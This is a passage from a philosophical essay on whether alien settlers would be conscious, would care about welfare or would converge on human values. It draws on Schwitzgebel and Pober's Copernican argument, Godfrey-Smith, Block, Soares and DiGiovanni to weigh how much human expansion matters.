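Some policies that Borisenko attributes to benevolent civilizations are not obviously benevolent towards newcomers. These civilizations settle new planets partly to leave fewer empty ones where hostile civilizations could evolve. They also destroy self-replicating probes, which Borisenko classes as pathologically hostile. One of Borisenko's two examples of a dangerous anomaly is a young civilization that wrongly concludes it is alone and starts expanding carelessly, which humanity might well do. Baum and colleagues describe a similar risk from aliens who value all civilizations equally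 and so might destroy a fast-growing one before it could harm the rest.

Observations so far do not support the theory either. Borisenko puts the probability of a benevolent civilization within 100 light-years at close to 1, and proposes that we have not noticed one because its beacon shines for only about a day every decade.

### Sustainable growth

Another argument implies that old civilizations will show restraint, but not that they will be peaceful. In *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) try to explain why we see no aliens. They quote one estimate that settlers spreading at a tenth of the speed of light would cross most of the galaxy within 650,000 years. They propose that civilizations cannot sustain exponential growth. Those that try either slow down or collapse, and those that have always grown slowly may not have reached us yet.

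Haqq-Misra and Baum draw their evidence from human societies. Exponentially growing populations often exhaust their resources, while others, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert, grow slowly and are no less intelligent. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) agrees that a history of successive colonial expansions misrepresents most human societies. Haqq-Misra and Baum also cite Easter Island as a population that collapsed after using up its resources, but this example is now weaker because geneticists who sequenced ancient genomes from the island reported in 2024 finding no sign of a collapse in the 1600s.

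Geometry supports the claim that exponential growth cannot be sustained. If the edge of a settled region moves outwards at a constant speed, the region's volume is proportional to the cube of its age in years, t, so it grows by a fraction of about 3/t each year. After 300 years, it is growing by only 1% a year, and after 3,000 years by 0.1%. A population that kept growing by 1% a year would soon run out of room, however fast the edge moved. But the edge need not slow down, so a civilization that gave up exponential growth could still cross the galaxy in 650,000 years.

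*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) makes a related objection. It accepts that exponential growth soon meets physical limits, but questions whether this would prevent many sustainable civilizations from filling a galaxy between them. Collapses have been common on Earth, but they have not permanently checked the growth of humanity's population or energy use. The sky would be empty only if every civilization failed before launching a single colony ship, or if the long-lived ones chose never to launch any.

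Baum and colleagues extend the argument from growth to behaviour. Sustainable human societies tend to protect their ecosystems, and aliens who already manage their resources well would have less need to take ours. But Baum and colleagues point out that aliens who protect their ecosystem only because they depend on it, and not for its own sake, might look after their own planet for a million years and have no objection to stripping another. They also describe a "maximally expansive" civilization, which spreads as fast as it sustainably can and would probably consume Earth's resources.

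This exception matters more for uA than the rule does, because civilizations that stay near home would not take humanity's place in distant galaxies.

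## Whether intelligent aliens would be conscious

The civilizations that expand furthest might consist of beings with no experiences. Consciousness is the capacity for any experience, such as seeing red, and sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. On the common view that only sentient beings can be better or worse off, settlers who weren't sentient would add nothing to uA themselves, however peaceful they were, though they might still create or harm sentient beings.

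Whether aliens would be conscious could greatly change the value of human expansion. Suppose conscious settlers would create as much value per unit of resources as humanity's descendants, and unconscious ones would create none. At a replacement share of 0.84, human expansion is then worth (1 − 0.84p)R, where p is the fraction of the replaced territory that conscious settlers would hold. That is 0.24R if p is 0.9 and 0.79R if p is 0.25. Unconscious settlers also could not suffer, so doubts about alien consciousness make both the best and the worst futures less likely.

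### The Copernican argument

Scientists have no agreed theory of consciousness to apply to aliens. In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) argue that we can reach a sensible default without such a theory. They extend the Copernican principle of cosmology, the assumption that, until evidence shows otherwise, we do not occupy a special position in the universe.

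Schwitzgebel and Pober begin their argument by defining a species as "behaviorally sophisticated" if it is capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation, whatever goes on inside its members. The aliens in their example build devices to extract food, store food for later, avoid dangers well in advance, use flexible signals to coordinate individuals who are far apart, and fly spacecraft at least as good as ours. Schwitzgebel and Pober set the standard at roughly the human level so that even people who think few animals are conscious can accept it. They take such behaviour to be enough for attributing consciousness, but not necessary for it.

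They then assume that at least 1,000 such species arise independently over the lifetime of the observable universe, or about one per billion galaxies. If humans were the only conscious species among them, or one of very few, we would be extraordinarily lucky. The others would appear to love, write poetry and worship their gods without having any conscious experience. We should not assume such luck under the Copernican principle of consciousness, which is that "among behaviorally sophisticated entities, we are not specially privileged with respect to consciousness".

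This principle doesn't show that most of these species are conscious. If 10% were, humans would be only mildly lucky to be among them. To support the stronger claim, Schwitzgebel and Pober appeal to simplicity and symmetry. They argue that if some sophisticated species lack consciousness, that should not be an arbitrary fact, and we should expect to find an important difference between them and the conscious ones. When we know of no such difference, we should take a sophisticated species to be conscious.

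The estimate of 1,000 species could be wrong. In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Pober and Schwitzgebel call it extremely conservative, because one survey found a median scientific estimate of over one technological civilization per galaxy. But Sandberg and colleagues' results are consistent with humanity being alone in the observable universe. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016) describes a weaker Copernican principle that would hold even then, namely that the processes that produced us have some chance, perhaps tiny, of occurring elsewhere.

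An error here does little harm to the estimate of uA. If there are no other species, nobody will take humanity's place, and alien consciousness doesn't matter. If there is one species per billion galaxies, the 20 billion galaxies of the affectable universe would produce about 20 species over their lifetime.

### What makes consciousness special

Copernican reasoning could easily prove too much, because everything is improbable if we describe it in enough detail. Any particular five playing cards had a chance of less than one in 300 million of being dealt in that order. Schwitzgebel and Pober reply that a royal flush is still special because it beats every other hand, strikes people as remarkable, and can be described in a few words. They think being the only conscious species would be like drawing a royal flush. Some philosophers regard consciousness as the main source of value in the universe,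 and most people would be dismayed to learn that they would never be conscious again.

Aliens might lack consciousness but have some other property that gives their lives as much meaning as consciousness gives ours. Schwitzgebel and Pober take this possibility from the philosopher Geoffrey Lee, and would broaden their principle to cover all such properties. If Lee's suggestion is right, a civilization without consciousness in our sense might still contain something just as valuable, so its settlements could have value.

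The argument also depends on the choice of comparison group. Humans are plainly special among things that contain carbon, such as plants and coal, so a Copernican principle about carbon would be false. Schwitzgebel and Pober answer that the reasoning applies only where we lack evidence. We already have good reason to think coal is not conscious, but we have no direct evidence about aliens whose behaviour is as complex as ours. Schwitzgebel and Pober make an exception for machines designed to imitate the outward signs of consciousness, since their design already explains those signs.

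### The anthropic objection

A harder objection is that only conscious beings can notice that they are conscious. Even if only one species in a thousand were conscious, every being that noticed its own consciousness would belong to one of those species. So our being conscious may not be evidence of how common consciousness is. Cosmologists already allow for a similar effect when they reason about location, since most of the universe is close to a vacuum but no observer should be surprised to live on a planet. *Fermi's Paradox* recommends combining Copernican reasoning with an allowance for such selection effects.

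Schwitzgebel and Pober reply that the answer depends on what counts as an observer. If aliens sent us the date of a supernova, we could use their report without knowing whether they felt anything. In this sense every sophisticated species is an observer, and the principle already compares humans only with other observers. But if observers have to be conscious, the principle implies only that humans are not unusually conscious compared with other conscious species. Schwitzgebel and Pober concede that this weaker version is useless for deciding whether aliens are conscious.

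In an earlier version of the paper, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2024) also ask us to imagine an alien studying humans and other sophisticated species from outside. It would see humans as one species among many and have no reason to think that only they are conscious. This is a good argument for giving every species the same chance of being conscious, but it doesn't show that the chance is high.

Suppose there are 1,000 sophisticated species and two theories seem equally likely. On the first, all of them are conscious. On the second, only one is, and it could equally have been any of them. The probability that humans would be conscious is 1 on the first theory and 1/1,000 on the second, so learning that humans are conscious favours the first by a thousand to one. But the probability that whoever asks the question would be conscious is 1 on both theories, so learning that the asker is conscious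 favours neither.

Philosophers disagree about which calculation is right. But the thousand-to-one result has the same weakness as the inference from humanity's early date, because nobody first learned that humans exist and then discovered that they are conscious.

This objection does not affect the appeal to simplicity, which does not depend on luck. Someone with no theory of consciousness has no reason to think that experience requires Earth's particular biology, so assuming that it does would be arbitrary. However, simplicity provides only a starting assumption, not evidence, so even a modest argument that consciousness depends on something rare could outweigh it.

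### Minds made of other materials

Pober and Schwitzgebel's working paper uses the Copernican principle to argue that consciousness does not require the materials of life on Earth. The argument has three premises:

- The universe contains at least 1,000 behaviourally sophisticated species.
- These species are made of substantially different materials.
- Some of the species made of different materials are conscious.

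Chemical evidence suggests that alien life could be made of different materials. Life on Earth builds its proteins from a standard set of 20 amino acids. About 10^54 other sets are possible using the same few elements, and a partial search found thousands that matched ours in some of the properties that make it useful.

Silicon might also play a larger part in life elsewhere. The chemist Frances Arnold and her colleagues got a bacterial protein to join silicon to carbon, a bond that life on Earth does not naturally make. In sulphuric acid, which is plentiful in Venus's clouds, silicon can form many more stable compounds than in water, while most other elements form far fewer. Life there might have molecules with silicon attached to a carbon backbone. A silicon backbone seems almost impossible, because the chains would form only in extreme cold and their building blocks only at high temperatures.

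An intelligent organism would also need billions of specialised cells, or something equivalent, and a signalling system that changes with experience. Life without cell membranes might never develop these. But Pober and Schwitzgebel see no reason why only Earth's chemistry could meet these requirements, since bacteria, fungi and plants send signals without neurons.

For the third premise, they suppose that at least 20% of the sophisticated species are conscious, because humans would be strikingly lucky if only 2% were. That gives 200 conscious species out of 1,000, and it would be odd if all 200 had our chemistry. The philosopher Hilary Putnam reached a similar conclusion about mental states in 1967. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* explains that this reasoning draws on convergent evolution, in which unrelated species facing similar problems evolve similar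 traits, very probably out of different physical parts.

The working paper's conclusion is more modest than it sounds, because a species with different amino acids would count as made of different materials even if it had cells, nerves and a brain much like ours. Nobody has yet found life with another biochemistry, and if Riché is right about the race between biochemistries, carbon-based life in water will take most of the territory anyway. The 20% figure comes from the Copernican principle, so the anthropic objection applies to it too. The argument works best against the view that only Earth's exact molecules can support experience.

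### Why a brain is hard to copy

Philosophers more often argue that materials don't matter to consciousness by imagining a surgeon who replaces a patient's neurons, one by one, with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. The patient behaves as before and keeps saying that nothing has changed. David Chalmers, who developed the argument in detail, thinks it would be very strange if the patient's experience had faded.

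Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, replies that no chip would do exactly what a neuron does. Each replacement would differ at least slightly, for instance by responding a millisecond later, and the differences would accumulate as the surgeon continued, so we would have no reason to assume that experience stayed the same. Chalmers answers that neurons are noisy, so a chip only has to stay within a neuron's own random variation. Godfrey-Smith responds that neurons also change with use and never respond twice in quite the same way, so comparing single responses misses differences that build up over time.

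*Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (Cao 2022) gives biological reasons to expect such differences. Neurons do much more than pass on electrical pulses, and the processes that keep them alive are intertwined with those that carry information. For example, nitric oxide passes through cell membranes and acts on structures inside, and astrocytes, a type of support cell, affect the signals between neurons. Anything that did all of this might have to be very similar to a neuron. Cao's claim is about whether other materials could reproduce the brain's organisation, and she leaves open whether the same organisation would always produce the same experience.

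Ned Block goes further and objects that the thought experiment assumes what it is meant to prove. Even if the patient's behaviour stayed the same, the experience might not. In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Block separates phenomenal consciousness, or what an experience is like, from access consciousness, which makes information available for reasoning, decisions and speech. Block thinks a machine might have access consciousness without phenomenal consciousness. The same could be true of aliens, in which case we could infer little from their skill at reasoning about whether they feel anything. According to *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room*, views like Block's hold that consciousness may depend on biological mechanisms below the level of computation.

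The critics disagree about which mechanisms matter. Block suggests the constant alternation between electrical and chemical signals in the brain. Godfrey-Smith suspects that any complex nervous system would have this alternation, and doesn't see how it would explain experience. He favours the slow electrical rhythms that spread across large parts of the brain and interact with the firing of individual cells. Block has asked him why the flicker of electric lights, which might disturb those rhythms, has no obvious effect on experience, and Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question. In an earlier paper, *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, Godfrey-Smith tried to ground experience in the processes that keep an organism alive. Pober and Schwitzgebel point out that many chemistries could support a metabolism.

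Pober and Schwitzgebel accept that nobody could build an exact copy of a brain from other materials, so human-like consciousness may well require something very like a human brain. But they deny that this shows anything about other kinds of consciousness. *Consciousness likely not unique to earthlings, paper says*, Sanford's (2026) summary of their paper, compares this to flight. Perhaps only an eagle can fly exactly like an eagle, but bats and insects also fly.

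The critics therefore undermine the replacement argument but do not show that aliens lack experience. Godfrey-Smith's theory would even support attributing consciousness to aliens whose cells produced large-scale rhythms of the right kind, whatever those cells were made of. Block is more cautious, holding, as Pober and Schwitzgebel describe his position, that similarity to humans in the right respects is the only sufficient ground for attributing consciousness to anything else. We would then not know whether a very different alien was conscious.

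Even if the Copernican side is right, the aliens' experience may be very unlike ours. This matters for uA because experience that was never pleasant or unpleasant would not amount to sentience.

### Consciousness as an accident of ancestry

Nate Soares, who attributes human kindness to an unusual evolutionary history, thinks consciousness may be another accident of that history. He gives odds of about 1:2 or 1:3 (a probability of 25–33%) that many, as opposed to few, advanced alien species are sentient, a word he uses interchangeably with "conscious". These odds assume that his understanding of consciousness contains no huge mistakes. He puts the chance of such mistakes at about one in four and says he doesn't know what his odds would be in that case, so his overall probability could be anywhere between about 19% and 50%.

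Soares uses an imaginary time machine to show that something can be very good at achieving a goal without being conscious. The machine produces a random series of actions, checks whether a chosen outcome has occurred, and resets time if it has not. If the chosen outcome is a universe full of paperclips, the machine keeps resetting until its random actions happen to set up factories, spacecraft and defences against anyone who would interfere. The machine does not plan, learn or think, although its actions would look like brilliant planning to an onlooker.

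The example proves only that this is possible in principle. Evolved animals cannot reset time, so they have to learn, remember and plan. Schwitzgebel and Pober similarly argue that imaginary machines that behave like people without any of the usual mental abilities could never evolve, because the obvious way to act reliably as if one had a long-term memory is to have one. But a species might have a real memory and make real plans without experiencing anything.

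Soares also asks us to suppose that people always think the words "I sneezed" after sneezing, and that this thought is what matters morally. Dogs sneeze for the same evolutionary reasons as humans, but it would be a mistake to conclude that they also have the thought. Similarly, an alien might pull its hand away from a flame for the same reasons we do but lack whatever further process makes the burn hurt. Soares distrusts our instincts about which beings have feelings, since people readily see feelings in stick figures.

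If Soares is right, the Copernican argument's appeal to simplicity is much weaker. That appeal depends on there being an important difference between conscious and unconscious species, whereas Soares suspects that the difference may be a quirk of human minds that few other species would share. Schwitzgebel and Pober explicitly set aside views on which consciousness isn't associated with anything of functional or otherwise striking importance. Soares's view is close to these, though he thinks consciousness affects what people say.

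Soares doesn't give the theory of consciousness behind his odds. He says he has an incomplete model of what happens in people just before they insist that they have experiences, and that a full argument would require explaining it. Without that model, nobody else can check whether consciousness is as rare as he thinks, so his odds are best read as a personal estimate. He also argues that consciousness is probably complicated because it interacts with many other mental abilities, but complicated traits aren't always rare. Eyes, for example, have evolved many times because they are useful.

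### Evidence from octopuses and insects

Other animals offer a partial test. Anyone asking about consciousness must belong to a conscious lineage, but they could ask even if octopuses and insects were not conscious. If consciousness evolved independently in one of those lineages, the anthropic objection would not apply to that case.

Suppose, for illustration, that consciousness had a 50% chance of originating a second time on Earth if it evolves easily, and a 1% chance if it is a rare accident. Confirming a second origin would then raise the odds that consciousness evolves easily from 1:3 to about 17:1.

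It would be difficult to confirm that intelligent aliens were conscious. Godfrey-Smith (2026), in *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*, reports that bees, flies and octopuses have brain rhythms similar to ours. In all three, as in humans, these rhythms change with sleep, anaesthesia and attention. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, around a third of them in its brain, while Godfrey-Smith estimates that a fly's brain has roughly 200,000.

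The most detailed evidence comes from flies. In an experiment Martyna Grabowska and colleagues published in 2020, flies saw a large and a small object flickering at different rates. Flies usually prefer the larger object, and their brain activity mostly matched its flicker. The researchers then used light to activate a reward circuit in the flies' brains and linked the reward to the smaller object. The flies became more likely to attend to that object, and a fast rhythm in their brains synchronized with its flicker. An earlier experiment found that brain activity in the same frequency range was much weaker when flies were in a sleep-like state.

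Godfrey-Smith admits that it would be more convincing to change the rhythm itself and see whether the fly's attention followed. Researchers have done something similar with people, whose memory improved when a device on the scalp made one slow rhythm more synchronised. The rhythms might also be a by-product of brain activity, like the hum of an old computer. Simple versions of them occur even in jellyfish-like animals such as Hydra, which has at most a few thousand neurons and is probably not conscious. Attention is also not the same as experience, so a fly could direct its attention without feeling anything.

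Even if octopuses and insects are conscious, their consciousness may not have evolved independently of ours. Their last common ancestor with humans may already have had nerve cells with such rhythms. If that ancestor was conscious in some simple way, Earth would have many conscious species but perhaps only one origin of consciousness. If it was not conscious, consciousness arose separately in at least two lineages. Godfrey-Smith thinks it more likely that consciousness emerged gradually, with no sharp line between animals that have it and those that lack it. In that case there may be no exact number of origins, and aliens might also be conscious to different degrees.

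Many neurons in molluscs, the group that includes octopuses, have branches that both receive and send signals, whereas vertebrate neurons usually have separate branches for each. Insects and octopuses have no cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain. If they are conscious, then consciousness doesn't require a brain structured like a human's. It might still require neurons, which all these animals have, and aliens might have nothing like them.

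Pober and Schwitzgebel extend their argument to simpler animals. If vertebrates, octopuses and some insects are conscious, and each galaxy has a million planets where comparable creatures evolve, then such creatures would evolve on about 10^18 planets in the observable universe. It would be surprising if only the creatures with Earth's chemistry were conscious.

### What would change the default

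Schwitzgebel and Pober allow evidence to override their default. If an alien species seemed unable to learn flexibly, or to represent itself in any complex way, there would be reason to doubt that it was conscious, because some theories hold that consciousness requires these abilities. A strange anatomy, such as a body of solid, undifferentiated wood, would also be a reason for doubt. A well-supported theory of consciousness could overturn the default for whole classes of aliens, for instance by showing that neurons support experience and hydraulic brains do not.

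Experiments on Earth could make it seem more or less likely that intelligent aliens would be conscious. If changing a fly's brain rhythms reliably changed its attention, Godfrey-Smith's theory would gain support. We would then have more reason to think aliens were conscious if their brains had similar rhythms, and less if they did not. If Soares published his model and it identified a specific quirk behind people's reports of experience, biologists could look for that quirk in other animals and estimate how easily it evolves.

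The aliens' writings might be better evidence of consciousness than their anatomy. People wonder whether others see the same red as they do, and how matter could feel anything. If a species that had never encountered humans wrote about the same puzzles, the simplest explanation would be that its members had experiences that puzzled them. We would have a specific reason to doubt that they felt anything if they had studied their own brains for a million years without ever raising the question.

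## Whether aliens or their machines would care about welfare

Even if every civilization begins with living animals, the ones that reach other galaxies might be machines. Dick (2003), in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, argues that most intelligence in the universe is probably artificial already. The first Sun-like stars formed about 12.5 billion years ago, and if intelligence then took five billion years to evolve, the oldest civilizations could be 7.5 billion years old. Culture changes much faster than genes. Under Dick's Intelligence Principle, any society that can improve its intelligence will do so, because otherwise it risks losing out to competitors. Dick expects this to lead to artificial minds within about a thousand years of the first computers. A civilization that lasts a billion years would then be biological for only a millionth of that time.

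The one-in-a-million figure depends on how long civilizations survive. If they typically last 10,000 years, about a tenth of them would be biological at any time. Dick also acknowledges that social scientists have no accepted theory of cultural evolution, so he extrapolates from trends on Earth. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) concludes that machines predominate under a wide range of assumptions, but it assumes that they dominate wherever they coexist with biological minds, which is much of what we want to know.

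For estimating uA, however, only the civilizations that spread matter, and the case for these being machines is stronger. Machines could tolerate vacuum, radiation and very long voyages. The philosopher Susan Schneider, in Nautilus' *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (2020), adds that an artificial mind is easy to back up and can run in many places at once. Biological settlers might follow, but the machines would probably arrive first.

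Machines need not share their makers' values. The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues in *Against the Empire* (2008) that the change to artificial life would remove most, if not all, biological motives. Among minds that can copy themselves, for example, words like "parent" and "kin" would mean something very different. Affection that evolved between relatives and partners might then survive only if someone built it in, and the builders might fail. Nate Soares guesses that a third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI, though he calls the guess wild. Dick thinks that artificial minds could do great good or great evil, and that we cannot infer from their intelligence which they would choose.

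### Why alien machines might feel nothing

The Copernican argument gives a default reason to think that sophisticated aliens are conscious, but Schwitzgebel and Pober do not apply it to machines that imitate the signs of consciousness. Their case for this exception starts from mimicry in animals. Monarch butterflies are poisonous, and predators have learned to avoid their wing pattern. Viceroy butterflies evolved a similar pattern because it keeps the same predators away, so we can fully explain the viceroy's pattern without supposing that it is poisonous. Similarly, people who say "hello" usually intend to greet someone, but a toy says "hello" because its designer wanted to please a child.

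Language models have the same structure, according to Schwitzgebel and Pober. The first stage of training scores a model only on how well its output matches human text, so if people had written different things about the same world, the model would produce different things too. Its fluent remarks about feelings are therefore no evidence that it has any, because what people wrote can explain them. Later training, which can reward correct answers or successful actions, makes models less purely imitative, but Schwitzgebel and Pober think the models' human-like language still comes mainly from imitation.

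This removes one reason to think that a machine is conscious, but it does not show that the machine isn't. A viceroy might be poisonous to some predators, and the easiest way to imitate a mind might sometimes be to have one. Pober and Schwitzgebel see no good evidence that existing AI is conscious, but they don't rule it out for future systems. The argument also would not apply to machines that learned mainly by acting in the world. In the 2024 version of their paper, Schwitzgebel and Pober guess that aliens would design interstellar probes to explore, repair themselves and devise theories rather than to charm an audience. They therefore extend the default assumption of consciousness to alien machines, but only tentatively.

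If a biological alien species expressed puzzlement about experience, that would be good evidence that it was conscious. The same puzzlement from a machine trained on its makers' books would tell us something about the makers but very little about the machine, because it could have picked up the puzzlement from the books.

Schneider doubts that machines would be conscious for reasons that don't depend on imitation. She suggests that whatever makes a chip good at processing information may not produce experience, so engineers might have to add consciousness deliberately. They might choose not to, because a company whose robots could suffer while cleaning up nuclear reactors would face accusations of slavery. A superintelligent machine might also remove its own consciousness to save effort. Humans need conscious attention mostly for unfamiliar tasks, and she compares a machine that has mastered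 everything to an experienced driver on a familiar road.

The comparison with a driver is less convincing for settlers, who would keep encountering unfamiliar planets and perhaps rivals as capable as themselves. Engineers also cannot reliably avoid building conscious machines unless they know which designs are conscious. Schneider herself has argued the other way, writing in the book chapter *Alien Minds* that superintelligent aliens would probably be conscious.

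Specialists on Earth are divided over whether machines will be conscious. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers in which 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100. He argues that nobody will know in time, because nobody knows which features of human experience are essential to consciousness. For instance, a conscious mind might have to represent its own experiences or join them into a single stream, and a machine could lack either feature. It is therefore much less certain that settlers would be conscious if they are machines than if they are animals.

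### Consciousness that fades

Biological aliens might lose consciousness too. Ćirković's *Permanence* examines an idea from Karl Schroeder's science-fiction novel of the same name. In the novel, consciousness evolves because it helps a species deal with surprises, and whatever the species masters becomes instinctive. Humans no longer have to think about walking, and over a very long time the same might happen with physics and engineering. Every conscious species in the story is eventually replaced by its descendants, which fit their surroundings so well that they need neither tools nor culture. A character compares these descendants to crocodiles. People could live in a swamp with the right equipment, but crocodiles, which only have to swim and eat, would take the swamp back as soon as the equipment failed.

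The palaeontologist David Raup had similarly speculated in 1987 that animals on other planets might evolve radio communication without being intelligent. Ćirković takes Schroeder's idea seriously but objects that a civilization could surround itself with layers of safeguards and add new ones as the old ones failed, with no clear reason why this could not go on indefinitely. Schroeder's idea also relies on treating all evolution as adaptation, a habit that *Fermi's Paradox* criticises.

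Creatures that had lost their tools could not launch ships to settle new territory, but they could still inherit what their ancestors had settled, which might be a great deal. The novel's aliens lose self-awareness, but they might still be able to suffer. Crocodiles may well feel pain, and a galaxy full of similar animals could contain an enormous amount of suffering, with nobody left to relieve it.

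### Feeling and caring

Aliens may be able to suffer without caring whether others do, and a machine might have been built to care even if it feels nothing. In the sense relevant to uA, caring means valuing the welfare of sentient beings in general for its own sake. This excludes those who are kind only to allies or only when it benefits them.

| Settlers | Example | Likely happiness and suffering |
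|---|---|---|
| Conscious and caring | Descendants of social animals that came to value the welfare of every sentient being | A great deal of happiness, and little suffering except by mistake |
| Conscious and uncaring | A species that enjoys its own life but uses other minds as tools or food | Happiness for the settlers, and possibly much more suffering among those they use |
| Unconscious and caring | Machines that continue to protect and create happy lives after their makers have died out | A great deal of happiness among the beings they look after |
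| Unconscious and uncaring | Machines that turn whole galaxies into monuments | Little of either, unless the machines create sentient minds for some other purpose |

Unconscious settlers who cared about welfare might have trouble recognising whom to help. Schneider suggests that an artificial mind could use its own experience as a starting point for recognising experience in us. An unconscious machine would have to rely on its makers' theory of consciousness. If that theory was wrong, the machine might devote a galaxy's resources to minds that seemed happy but felt nothing, or ignore minds that were in agony.

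Machines that are unconscious and uncaring could still do harm. For instance, they might try to predict what a rival species would do by simulating its members in such detail that the simulations could suffer. The machines would have no reason to stop, even though they had no wish to hurt anyone.

Soares has guessed how common different kinds of aliens are, using slightly different categories. He divides species by whether they are conscious and by whether humans would, on reflection, see them as "brethren" or as merely filling space with copies of a trivial object. He guesses that unconscious brethren are the most common, followed by unconscious space-fillers, conscious brethren and conscious space-fillers. Brethren need not care about welfare, since Soares would include even aliens who traded with humans only because they could not kill them.

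Soares's ranking therefore reflects his doubts about alien consciousness more than any estimate of how many aliens care about welfare. If the ranking is right, most alien territory contains little happiness and little suffering. Soares expects most of it to look decent or mediocre to humans, with few wonders or horrors. He has no data on aliens and says he would not be surprised if space-fillers outnumber brethren.

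### From feeling to concern

Evolved aliens that are sentient have at least a starting point for caring about welfare. Every animal has to avoid injury and find food, and natural selection can make it do so through pain and pleasure. An alien with such feelings knows from its own life that some experiences are bad, which a machine that only detects damage would not know. Anthony DiGiovanni wrote in 2021 that evolved aliens would plausibly care about spreading sentient life roughly as much as humans do, and that this would carry the same risks of great suffering (quoted in Riché, *Longtermist Implications of Aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*).

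A being can dislike its own pain without caring about a stranger's. Many social animals feel empathy, but usually only for their companions. Reasoning might widen their concern, since someone upset by a companion's pain can ask why the same pain should matter less in a stranger. But this question only troubles those who want their concern to be consistent, and an alien could answer without contradiction that it cares about companions because they are companions.

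Uncaring settlers might also spare others in return for payment. Suppose they run software that suffers, and a painless version would cost 1% more. A neighbour who cared could offer them 2% to switch, and both sides would be better off. Soares suggests that humans could also trade for the rights of a weaker species living in another civilization's territory. For such agreements to work, neighbours must be able to communicate and to check what happens far inside foreign territory. The agreements could also backfire, because uncaring settlers who learn that someone will pay to prevent suffering can profit from threatening to cause it.

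### Factory farming and impartial concern

Humans feel pain, sympathise with animals, understand moral arguments and could pay farmers to treat livestock better. They still kill around 80 billion land animals a year for food, mostly chickens, and raise most of these animals in factory farms. Very few people want chickens to suffer, but crowded sheds make meat cheaper, the chickens have nothing to trade, and most customers never see them. Space settlers who could save resources by using minds that suffer would face the same temptation on a much larger scale.

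Factory farming has existed on its present scale for less than a century, and people may abandon it when they can produce meat more cheaply without animals. But if they abandoned it only because of the price, we would have little reason to expect them to treat the next useful kind of mind any better.

Whether aliens would do better depends partly on where impartial concern comes from. DiGiovanni reasons that if this concern is a by-product of evolved cooperation and rational reflection, aliens would plausibly care about reducing suffering about as much as humans do. But it might be a cultural accident. He cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, whose 2020 book *The WEIRDest People in the World* traces the unusual psychology of modern Westerners to the medieval Church. Henrich argues that the Church broke up Europe's large kin groups by forbidding marriage between cousins, and that people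 who could no longer rely on relatives came to trust strangers and apply the same rules to everyone. Aliens would have had no such Church, but DiGiovanni counters that cultures with impartial values might result from economic conditions that other civilizations would share.

Human history suggests that impartial ideals did not come from a single accident. In China, the philosopher Mozi taught impartial care for everyone more than 2,000 years ago, and Jains and Buddhists in India extended moral concern to animals. These ideas arose without the medieval Church, and Henrich's theory is mainly about fairness between human strangers, not concern for animals. But Mozi's school died out, and Jains are a tiny minority in India today. It seems easier to arrive at impartial concern than to get a whole society to act on it, and uA depends on how settlers act.

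### How shared sentience can make things worse

Sentient aliens would be more likely than unconscious ones to create happy lives, but also miserable ones. The researcher Brian Tomasik, in another passage that Riché quotes, warns that computations inspired by human minds might contain more of what we would count as suffering, because those minds would be more familiar to us. The same could be true of sentient aliens, who might model their workers and simulated people on themselves. They would also know from experience how effective the threat of pain is.

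DiGiovanni argues that beings whose values had nothing to do with ours would tend to create less of what we consider good, but also less of what we consider bad. He suspects they would create only modestly less of the bad, because he sees reasons to think bad things are simpler than good ones. If so, beings with very strange goals could still produce bad things by accident. Soares agrees that aliens who share more of our concerns could do worse by our standards as well as better, but guesses that sharing them helps on balance.

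Whether sentient settlers would be better than unconscious ones depends on how many of them would care about welfare. Suppose, for illustration, that caring settlers create a value of 1 per unit of resources, uncaring ones −0.2, and unconscious ones 0. Sentient settlers are then better on average if more than a sixth of them care. Someone who gave more weight to suffering might put the uncaring settlers at −2, and would then prefer unconscious settlers unless more than two thirds of the sentient ones cared.

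## Whether reflection would bring alien and human values together

Settlers who begin by caring about nobody's welfare might change, because a civilization that lasts for millions of years has plenty of time to reconsider the values it inherited. Its reflective values, the ones it would hold after learning more and thinking longer, could differ greatly from its original ones. If reflection led every species to the same conclusions, ancestry would matter much less, and uA would be close to uH.

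Moral realists have the most obvious reason to hope that reflection would bring alien and human values together, because they think there are moral truths for every species to discover. But moral realism doesn't imply that aliens would be good.

### Four conditions for a moral truth to matter

A moral truth would improve what aliens do with a galaxy only if it exists, both humans and aliens can discover it, those who discover it want to act on it, and they discover it before lock-in. The table gives each condition an invented probability, assuming the conditions above it hold.

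| Condition | Illustrative probability | Overall probability if this condition were certain |
|---|---|---|
| A moral truth exists | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Both species can discover it | 0.7 | 0.15 |
| Discovering it motivates them | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| They discover it before lock-in | 0.6 | 0.18 |

The overall probability is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 0.11, even though each condition is at least as likely as not. Certainty about existence or about motivation would double it. A convinced realist is already certain about existence and so starts from 0.21. For that person motivation matters most, because the probability would rise to 0.42 if everyone who discovered the truth acted on it.

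These figures are for one species, but alien and human values come together only if humanity's descendants are also motivated in time. If the two species' chances of this are independent, the probability that both end up acting on the truth is 0.5 × 0.7 × (0.5 × 0.6)², or about 0.03. If they succeed or fail together, the probability stays at about 0.11. That is not the probability that aliens are good, because aliens who never find the truth could still treat others well out of inherited fondness or for trade.

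### The case for agreement

In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit predicted that nearly everyone would agree about ethics if they knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences such as self-interest. He also argued that the best versions of three rival moral theories support the same principles, and compared their defenders to climbers on different sides of one mountain. He accepted that if people would still disagree deeply under such ideal conditions, it would be hard to believe that they can recognise moral truths.

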